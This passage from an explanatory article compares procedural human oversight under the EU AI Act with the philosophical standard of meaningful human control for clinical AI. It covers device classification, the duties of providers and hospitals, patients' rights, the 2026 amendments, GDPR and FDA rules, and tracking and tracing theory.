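# Meaningful Human Control and Procedural Human Oversight as Standards for Clinical AI

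## Clinical AI and two standards for human control

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform, record or make decisions in the care of patients. Hospitals and practices use it to analyse scans, estimate risks, draft medical notes and answer patients' questions. Lawmakers and ethicists broadly agree that humans should stay in control of it, but they agree much less about what that control requires. There are two competing standards. Procedural oversight, the approach of the European Union's AI Act, is a set of duties to build the software so that people can supervise it and to give a competent person that job. Meaningful human control, an idea from philosophy, instead sets the goal that what the software does should be responsive to human reasons. In medicine, these include the reasons that apply to one particular patient.

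Clinicians have adopted AI fast enough to make the choice between the two standards a practical one. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of 1,692 US physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% adds physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes usage logs from 950,000 US clinicians on OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions,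 often outside the clinician's own specialty. Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (November 2026) reports a survey by the company Doximity in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily, though a vendor's poll deserves less weight. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a United Nations summary of a World Health Organization (WHO) report, states that 74% of EU countries use AI in diagnostics and 63% use chatbots to support patients. These figures count countries, and the data end in March 2025, so they reveal little about how many patients the tools reach.

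### What each kind of tool hands to the clinician

Clinical AI includes different kinds of systems, and the work left to the clinician varies among them, as Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues point out in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), an ethical analysis of AI-assisted care.

Image-analysis software detects patterns in X-rays, MRI scans and photographs of the skin or retina. The clinician receives a marked region, a probability of disease, or no mark at all. A missing mark is probably harder to check, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. A radiologist still has to read the image against the patient's history and the reason for the scan. Clinicians can seldom tell why a deep-learning model flagged something, so Omeljančiuk and colleagues say they should at least know the tool's measured performance, its known failures, and the make-up of the population whose data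 was used to train it.

Some products also decide which images a radiologist sees. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) describes a prostate MRI tool that rules out disease in some scans and sends uncertain ones for manual review. (MDR is the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and SaMD is software as a medical device.) Users must also be able to override the tool by disregarding, changing or reversing its output. If the image is poor or the result looks inconsistent with the scan, they should pass the case to a radiologist and record why. The radiologist therefore has control only over cases sent on by the software or by a user who notices a problem.

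Decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a patient. It combines many kinds of data, and its output can look like a conclusion even though it rests on assumptions that may not hold. Omeljančiuk and colleagues give the example of a predicted fall in risk that assumes the patient follows the treatment fully. A doctor who does not know this will promise too much to a patient who often skips tablets. The doctor also needs to know whether a figure describes this patient or a population average.

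An ambient scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The error a clinician is most likely to miss is an omission, because spotting one requires remembering the conversation as well as reading the draft carefully. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a proposed compliance framework, therefore suggests that a clinician review and approve each document. The weakness of this remedy is that approving a note is quicker than reviewing it, so a busy clinician may approve notes without properly reviewing them.

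Conversational systems deal with patients directly, so by default no clinician checks the output before it reaches the patient. The same framework proposes a mandatory route to a human for these systems. This route helps only if a person or a system recognises when a human should take over. Patients may be slow to recognise this. Omeljančiuk and colleagues note that clinical chatbots simulate attentiveness, that patients may find them more empathic than clinicians, and that people can come to trust them as they would trust a person, although a chatbot has no obligations to anyone.

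Agentic systems, a newer group of products, carry out several steps of a task without waiting for approval at each one. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026) contrasts them with decision support, where the clinician can still choose whether to act on a recommendation. Because an agentic system may already have acted, its supervisor needs to know what it has done, what it will do next and how to stop it, not only whether one recommendation is sound.

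### Why a human stands between output and patient

People give three reasons for putting a human there, and often run them together.

One reason for human review is to catch errors. A tool trained on a narrow group of patients may fail on a more diverse one, and an algorithm that works in one hospital can fail in the next because staff use it differently. A clinician who can see the patient has information that the software lacks. Whether review improves accuracy is an empirical question, because reviewers must correct more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concede that clinicians tire, fix on first impressions and settle on a diagnosis too early. As the software gets more accurate, this argument for review depends increasingly on whether clinicians notice the mistakes the software still makes.

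Fitting care to the patient is a separate purpose from catching errors, because it remains even when the output is correct. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Automation* with an invented case. A child with complex congenital heart disease takes several medicines, and decision-support software reports a raised probability of an adverse reaction to one of them and proposes modifying the treatment. Even if the prediction is reliable, it does not determine what to do. If an equally effective alternative exists and the child can switch safely, changing the medicine makes sense. If the medicine is keeping the child stable, the alternatives carry substantial risks and close monitoring is feasible, it may be more reasonable to continue the medicine and monitor the child. The choice also depends on the family's concerns and earlier experience of treatment.

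The remaining purpose is to keep someone answerable. Nobody can discipline software, and a patient who is harmed needs a person or organisation that can explain the decision and make amends. David Novillo Ortiz, an adviser on data and AI at the WHO's European office, warned that without clear legal standards, patients may have no clear path to redress. Liability also matters to doctors, who put clear liability frameworks first when the American Medical Association asked them to rank regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI.

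Human control can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A doctor who signs every output without reading it gives the patient someone to hold responsible but catches no errors. A second algorithm might catch more errors than a tired doctor, but it would have no standing to weigh a family's fears, and it would still be unclear who is responsible for the result. So saying that a human is "in control" of a clinical system means little without saying what the control is for.

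Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, is the most direct threat to clinicians' ability to catch errors. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes clinicians accepting a suggestion without enough scrutiny even when it contradicts other evidence or their own judgement. The clinician stops being an independent evaluator and becomes what Tambone and colleagues call a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output.

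Answerability is threatened by the responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. The clinician could neither predict nor reconstruct the output, and the developer never saw the patient. Medical teams have long shared responsibility, but each member can in principle explain their part when questioned. Omeljančiuk and colleagues attribute the new difficulty to an opaque contribution that nobody can explain.

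### A legal standard and a moral one

Procedural oversight is human oversight in the form of documentable duties, such as design features, training, assigned staff and override functions. The leading example is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, those in the categories that carry the Act's strictest duties. Most AI medical devices are high-risk. The system must be designed for oversight by its provider, the company or other body that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, usually the hospital or practice that uses the system, must then assign oversight to a competent person, the overseer, who is often a clinician. The Act is law, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service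 updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, including medical devices. Researchers' knowledge of human oversight in hospitals therefore comes from before Article 14 was binding on anyone.

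Meaningful human control is a normative standard under which a system's behaviour should respond to relevant human reasons (tracking) and be traceable to people who understand the system and can answer for it (tracing). The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it its best-known philosophical form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Medicine has no single standard version. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed 42 health-related records from 2016 to 2021 and found no robust concept for health. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for the control. The rest most often named alignment with ethical or legal norms, or the attribution of responsibility. Their search ended in September 2021, and later work is more definite. For Omeljančiuk and colleagues,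 meaningful human control in medicine requires a clinician to judge, together with the patient, whether using the output is appropriate for that patient. This is narrower than the philosophical version, in which the person who understands the system may be a designer working outside the hospital.

The two standards are less distinct than their names suggest. Article 14 already contains the word "effectively", and Tambone and colleagues conclude from the Act's provisions that a clinician who lacks the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge an output cannot meaningfully supervise the system, even if the staffing plan assigns them to do so. Omeljančiuk and colleagues consider the Act necessary but not sufficient, because it lets people override an output without specifying what an override should protect. Part of the dispute is whether the law itself falls short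 or hospitals are likely to implement it poorly.

### Three questions for the comparison

Comparing the two standards requires asking who is accountable for safety, where in the clinical encounter control operates, and what compliance with a procedure shows.

The AI Act makes the provider mainly responsible for the product's safety and gives the deployer, here the hospital, duties over its use. The hospital assigns oversight to a clinician, who depends on a system that others designed, bought and configured. Clinicians are still accountable under the law and medical ethics for decisions they reach with AI, even when, as UNRIC notes, they may not fully grasp how the tool works. A standard that gives clinicians more to judge could protect patients better, but it could also leave clinicians blamed for failures that began with the provider or the hospital.

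The standards also place control at different points. Omeljančiuk and colleagues locate the Act's question, about safety, before and around the encounter between clinician and patient, and their own question, about appropriateness, inside it. In the heart case, a hospital can arrange design checks, training and staffing before the child arrives, but it cannot decide in advance whether the child should stay on the medicine. The clinical version of meaningful human control is hard to apply to chatbots because it presupposes a clinician in the encounter, and a patient-facing system may not involve one.

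A hospital's records can establish that an override function exists and that the overseer attended a course, but not that the overseer would notice a wrong output on a busy afternoon. A log with very few overrides could equally mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its outputs. EU data protection law restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* questions whether formal human involvement is enough to avoid that restriction when a clinician routinely defers to the AI. Hille and colleagues describe a similar problem with meaningful human control, the "labelling gap", in which people may treat the label itself as a justification for using a system when nobody has examined whether its use is ethically defensible in that institution.

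## What Article 14 and related rules require, and of whom

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so a hospital first needs to know which of its tools are high-risk. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, this classification depends more on what the manufacturer intends a tool for than on how heavily a clinician relies on it.

### When a medical tool becomes high-risk

Most AI medical devices are classed as high-risk under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. That law must also require a notified body to assess the product before sale. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against the law. Section A of Annex I lists the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood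 or tissue).

Device law therefore largely determines which clinical AI tools Article 14 covers. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Devices in all three classes need assessment by a notified body. Most other software is in class I, where manufacturers usually certify their own products. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes these self-certified devices as a narrow exception. Because the AI Act relies on the device classes, any change to Rule 11 would also change how many tools need human oversight under Article 14.

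The condition about safety components matters for AI inside a larger device, such as a scanner. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance and does not affect safety is excluded. The provider has some influence over the result because it chooses the intended purpose, but the failure test limits this. For example, a manufacturer could not exempt software that calculates a radiation dose by describing it as a convenience feature. The new definition changes nothing for a stand-alone diagnostic program, because the program is itself the product.

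Article 6(2) also classifies software as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, whether or not it is a medical device. The health-related uses include evaluating emergency calls, setting priorities for sending ambulances, and triaging emergency patients. The list also covers software that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential services such as health care, and software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance.

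Article 6(3) offers providers of Annex III systems an exemption from high-risk classification that is not available for high-risk medical devices. A provider can use it after concluding that its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which probably include most triage tools, since they evaluate the health of individual patients. If a triage tool is also a medical device, its provider must follow the assessment procedure in device law under the amended Article 43.

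Ambient scribes can fall outside the high-risk class. The MDR covers software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A scribe that only transcribes a consultation and arranges the text into a note has no such purpose, and Annex III has no entry for clinical documentation. A scribe that also suggests a diagnosis does have a medical purpose, and Rule 11 would normally place it in class IIa or higher. Products between these two are harder to classify. A summary that leaves out a symptom can affect the next doctor's decision as much as a wrong suggestion can, yet the manufacturer may describe the product as a documentation aid. General chatbots are also hard to classify when clinicians ask them medical questions but the developer has stated no medical purpose. Hospitals may still choose to closely supervise tools outside the high-risk class, but Article 14 does not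 require anyone to make that supervision possible.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. The 2026 amendment left their wording alone.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and build the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A yearly audit of past outputs would therefore not be enough on its own.

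Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a doctor running software designed for adults on a teenager's scan. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data quality and accuracy. Human oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, and a provider should not be able to excuse a poorly validated model by saying that a doctor reviews its output.

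Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. It allows two types of measures, which a provider may combine. The provider can build measures into the product where this is technically feasible, such as a display that shows when an image is too poor to analyse. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every scan that the software marks as normal. The provider chooses either type before the product reaches the market, so it has to anticipate hospitals it may never have seen. For example, a second reading is practical in a university hospital but may be impossible in a clinic with one radiologist.

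Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. For software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, the five abilities would mean roughly the following:

- **(a) Understand and monitor.** The radiologist can learn what the software does well and badly, for example that it often misses tumours behind the heart, and can watch for anomalies. Some anomalies are visible only across many patients. If the software starts to flag twice as many scans after the hospital replaces its X-ray machine, a radiologist who sees one image at a time may not notice.
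- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The radiologist keeps this tendency in mind. The text sets no requirement that anyone measure it or reduce it.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 0.8 could be an 80% probability of cancer, or it could mean that the scan looks more suspicious than 80% of others. The radiologist needs to know which.
- **(d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** This power exists "in any particular situation", so a provider cannot reserve a group of patients for whom the software's result is final.
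- **(e) Intervene or stop the system safely.** A stop button adds little to a program that reads one image and finishes. It matters more for a device that acts continuously, such as an automated insulin pump. Cutting off insulin can itself harm the patient, so the designer has to work out in advance what a safe halt looks like.

Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, so the provider's duty is to make oversight possible. If a radiologist can reject the software's marks but never does, the provider may still have complied in full. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct), no maximum number of cases per hour and no duty to test whether overseers notice errors. The requirement also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers can argue that a low-risk product needs fewer features.

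The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 supports reading Article 14 as more than a procedural requirement. A regulator could reasonably decide that people cannot effectively oversee a product if its interface hides a warning three menus deep. The provision does not yet apply, so it is unknown how far regulators will take that reasoning, and scholars dispute whether Article 14 is merely procedural.

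The legislators wrote a stricter rule in paragraph 5 for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 14 has no equivalent requirement that a person actually check a cancer diagnosis or a decision to withhold treatment before anyone acts on it. The contrast confirms that paragraph 4 is about people's capacity to oversee a system. Two-person checks would be expensive across a whole health system, which may be a good reason not to require them.

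### What providers must disclose and hospitals must arrange

Overseers depend on what the provider discloses about a product, so Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that deployers can understand. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its measured level of accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for the specific groups of people on whom the hospital will use it. They must also describe the Article 14 oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs. In the X-ray example, the instructions should disclose the system's weakness in the area behind the heart.

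The requirements for explaining individual outputs are less strict. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output "where applicable", which does not oblige a provider to build such capabilities. Article 13(1) requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A provider might meet that standard with good performance data and a clear account of what a score means, without showing why the model flagged a particular scan.

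Article 26 applies to the deployer, in this case the hospital, which must take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions. Under Article 26(2), the hospital must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The requirement of authority goes beyond Article 14, because a provider can build an override button but only the hospital can give a junior doctor permission to use it. A hospital that required a senior manager's approval for every override would struggle to show that its named overseer had the necessary authority.

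The provision is vaguer on workload and does not mention time, although "necessary support" could reasonably include it. Tambone and colleagues treat time as a condition of meaningful supervision, and the other conditions do little to help a radiologist who has 30 seconds per scan. Article 26(3) complicates that reading because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could cite this freedom to defend a heavy caseload, though a regulator could answer that it does not extend to making oversight impossible.

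Several other duties in Article 26 support the overseer's work:

- The hospital must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them.
- It must monitor the system, suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents.
- It must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently.

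By monitoring the system, the hospital could catch the doubled flag rate that an individual radiologist would miss. Such monitoring is therefore needed alongside the ability described in Article 14(4)(a), but the Act does not specify who in the hospital should check the figures or how often.

A looser training duty already applies to all AI, not only high-risk systems. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. A hospital using an ambient scribe could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some doctors learned little from it. Article 26(2) is stricter because it requires the person assigned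 to oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence.

None of these provisions places a duty on the overseer as an individual. However, a doctor who works alone and uses AI under their own authority is a deployer, and would have to meet a hospital's obligations without its resources. For employed clinicians, the duty to review an output carefully comes from professional standards, employment contracts and national medical law.

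### What patients are entitled to know

The AI Act gives some patients a right to be told that AI is being used and to have its role explained. Many patients whose doctors use AI medical devices do not get these rights, because several provisions that mention people affected by high-risk AI apply only to systems listed in Annex III. A diagnostic device that is high-risk solely through Article 6(1) is not on that list.

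| Provision | What it requires | AI medical device outside Annex III | Annex III system, such as emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(11) | The deployer tells people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them | No | Yes |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | No | Yes |
| Article 50(1) | The provider designs the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | Yes, if it interacts with them directly | Yes, if it interacts with them directly |
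| Article 86 | The deployer explains, on request, the AI's role in certain significant decisions and the main elements of the decision | No | Yes |

A patient who arrives at an emergency department where software ranks people by urgency must be told about the software, and may be able to demand an explanation if the ranking has a serious adverse effect. A patient has neither right under these provisions when software finds no cancer in their scan. This difference is odd, because a missed cancer could be far more harmful than a long wait.

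Article 50(1) does not fill the gap, because software that analyses a scan in the background does not interact with the patient. It does cover patient-facing chatbots, whether or not they are high-risk, unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. Article 50(1) took effect on 2 August 2026, so for these systems the duty to disclose AI applies earlier than the duty to make human oversight possible. Disclosure helps a patient decide how far to trust a chatbot, but does not give the patient access to a clinician.

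Patients may have further rights under national laws on informed consent and medical records, or under data protection law. Those laws vary, and a doctor's general duty to explain a treatment does not always include a duty to say which software contributed to the decision. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want patients to share in the judgement about whether an output suits them, but for most AI-assisted diagnosis, the AI Act does not ensure that patients know an output exists.

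### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in medical devices. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Negotiators agreed on the amendment on 7 May 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

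Medical devices were one of the main points of dispute. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, published by the medical technology industry's trade association, reports that the Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into sector laws, while the Council wanted the AI Act and device law to apply in parallel. The Council's position prevailed and the MDR stayed in Section A of Annex I, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply directly to high-risk AI devices if the law does not change again before August 2028.

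Manufacturers did gain a new Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate device law and obliges it to adopt the detailed rules, known as delegated acts, by 2 August 2027. The Commission may limit a requirement only if device law provides equivalent or higher protection and the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which includes human oversight by design in Article 14 but excludes the hospital's duties in Article 26. The Commission could therefore decide that a manufacturer's work under the MDR already satisfies part of Article 14, but hospitals would still have to assign a competent overseer. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce errors of use through ergonomic design and to consider the training of intended users, which overlaps with Article 14's interface requirements.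 But the MDR has no express rule on automation bias or on the power to override an output, so the Commission would probably find it hard to show equivalence for the whole of Article 14.

Many devices may also avoid the rules through Article 111(2), which gives a grace period to high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules begin. The European Parliament and Council clarified that the grace period covers the whole type and model. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a scan-reading program in 2029 that its manufacturer never had to design for Article 14. The exemption applies to operators in general, including deployers, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for use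 by public authorities.

The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to release products before August 2028 and then avoid major redesigns. Medical AI often needs updating as equipment and patients change, so some products will lose the exemption sooner than manufacturers want. Manufacturers might keep other products on older designs for longer than is good for patients. How often this happens will depend on which changes regulators treat as significant.

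### The proposal to put device law first

A separate reform could remove most of these duties from medical devices before they apply. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission adopted its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, mainly to simplify the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics. The proposal would also move both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

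The move would have a large effect. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Article 2(2) applies only a handful of the AI Act's provisions, mostly on classification, testing and amendments to other laws. Articles 13, 14 and 26 are not among them. A device could still be labelled "high-risk" while device law determined nearly all of its obligations. On a literal reading, Article 50(1) would also cease to apply, so the AI Act would no longer require a class IIa chatbot to disclose that it is AI, though it would still require this of a wellness chatbot that is not a medical device.

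The Commission's plan would put AI requirements for medical devices in device law. Legislators have already done something similar for machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved to Section B. The European Parliament and Council ordered the Commission to write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to copy includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so a medical version of the same arrangement would keep the requirement for oversight by design but omit the duty to assign oversight to a trained and authorised person.

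Manufacturers support a single framework. In the same newsletter, MedTech Europe argues that putting AI requirements into the MDR would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping high standards of safety and performance. The association's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends the Parliament's similar position on the 2026 amendment against the charge of deregulation, arguing that it neither deleted nor weakened the high-risk requirements for devices. The concern about overlap is reasonable, because a manufacturer that must satisfy two laws may have to produce two sets of evidence about the same risk, and the extra work can delay a useful product.

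*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a Health Action International briefing by three legal and technology researchers, sets out the opposing case. The researchers wrote it in March against the Parliament's amendments, which would have made the same move to Section B. They object that safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of when these would arrive or what they would cover, while hospitals were already using the software. They also dispute the benefit of the move, because the AI Act already lets manufacturers include its requirements in the assessment that device law demands.

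Their objection about hospitals is stronger. Many risks arise when clinicians use a product, not when a manufacturer puts it on the market, but the MDR focuses on manufacturers. Health Action International argues that without the AI Act, hospitals would lack clear requirements to monitor AI and train staff, and clinicians would lack guidance on when to question it. The industry's complaint about duplication does not apply here if device law has nothing comparable to the hospital's duty to assign a competent overseer.

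The objection about timing is easier to meet, since legislators could set a deadline for the new requirements, as they did for machinery. They could also write hospitals' duties into device law or leave Article 26 in force for medical devices. Moving AI requirements into device law need not weaken human oversight, but moving only the manufacturers' requirements could. National laws would still oblige hospitals to provide safe care, but they would differ across the 27 member states and often not mention AI.

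Governments have so far been sympathetic to the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several national delegations supported limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices. Some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Delegations also questioned several of the proposal's other powers to change requirements through delegated acts, which are one of the tools through which AI safeguards would return.

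The Parliament's public health committee voted to advance the proposal on 3 December 2026. The committee's version largely retains the original proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from product testing, so they have an interest in the outcome.

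National health ministers followed within days, reaching a political agreement on 8 December based on a compromise from the Irish presidency of the Council, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the ministers' changes but again warned about weaker AI safety requirements. The full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union. The Parliament and the Council must then agree on one text. Until they do, medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

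### How data protection law and the US test differ

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to clinical AI, whatever its risk class. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. When the decision relies on health data, the exceptions are narrower and generally require explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

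Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician makes the final decision, so the central issue is how much the clinician must contribute. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In SCHUFA, a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it. By analogy, a doctor's signature might not keep a hospital outside Article 22 if the hospital almost always follows a risk score.

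Article 22 is more demanding than Article 14 in one way, because it depends on what the human did. If a radiologist could have overridden the software but never considered doing so, the system may meet Article 14's design requirement while the patient still receives a decision that was automated in substance. But Article 22 is also much narrower. It no longer applies once a human has made a real contribution, even a poor one, and it offers little protection against a tool that influences the doctor's judgement without determining it.

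The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses human review to decide whether some software is a medical device in the first place. Under a law from 2016, decision support falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
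- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Image-analysis tools fail the first criterion and chatbots for patients fail the third, so both can still count as devices even if their output is well explained. For other software, the last criterion is usually the hardest to meet. FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what evidence supports it. The agency doubts that independent review is realistic when a clinician must act immediately. The revision also relaxed enforcement for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

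A US developer may avoid device regulation by making its software's reasoning reviewable, while an EU provider of a high-risk device must make oversight possible and is still regulated afterwards. The US approach rewards explanation, which may help a careful doctor find a mistake. But the US test concerns what the developer intends and discloses, so software can pass it even if most doctors never read the explanation.

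## The philosophical theory of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became established through *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The organisation is named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the controlling system applied the laws of war properly. The two positions are compatible only if "human control" can mean as little as setting a mission's parameters.

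Article 36 asked that the operator and planners have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects before each individual attack. It also asked that a person then start the attack by a positive action, and that the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack be accountable for the result. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

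The phrase "meaningful human control" spread without a shared definition. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noted that people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a whole weapon system and another might mean control over a single strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that policymakers and engineers who agreed on the principle had no detailed theory from which to derive laws or design rules. Their 2018 account tries to supply one by drawing on the philosophy of free will.

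### Guidance control

Philosophers of free will ask when people control their own behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. Some think responsibility requires a power to act independently of ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. On that view, handing a decision to a machine could seem to end human responsibility, since the machine has no such power. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for an action even if causes fully explain it, provided they have the right kind of rational control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven prefer this approach because it leaves open whether people stay responsible when they act through machines.

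John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of responsibility calls the kind of control that responsibility requires "guidance control". The process leading to an action must respond to reasons, meaning that a person given strong reasons to act differently would recognise them and act on them in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, accept that they ought to go out, and still find it almost impossible. Staying inside comes from their own mind, but it does not respond to a reason they accept.

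Guidance control also requires that the process behind a decision be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. People own this process only if they believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knew it was random and chose to rely on it.

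Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory by counting machines as part of the process through which people act. If a hospital uses software to help make treatment decisions, the process that has to respond to reasons includes the software, its interface and the staff. Responsiveness to reasons becomes their tracking condition, and ownership becomes their tracing condition.

### Tracking

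A system meets the tracking condition if it responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make "responds" precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their belief follows the truth. Take a system that checks whether some fact P holds, for example that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The system tracks P if two statements are true:

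- If P were the case, the system would register P.
- If P were not the case, the system would not register P.

The system must also track the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that if those reasons were different, its behaviour would change to match. Prescribing software that detects a patient's penicillin allergy and recommends penicillin anyway would track the fact but not the doctor's reason for caring about it.

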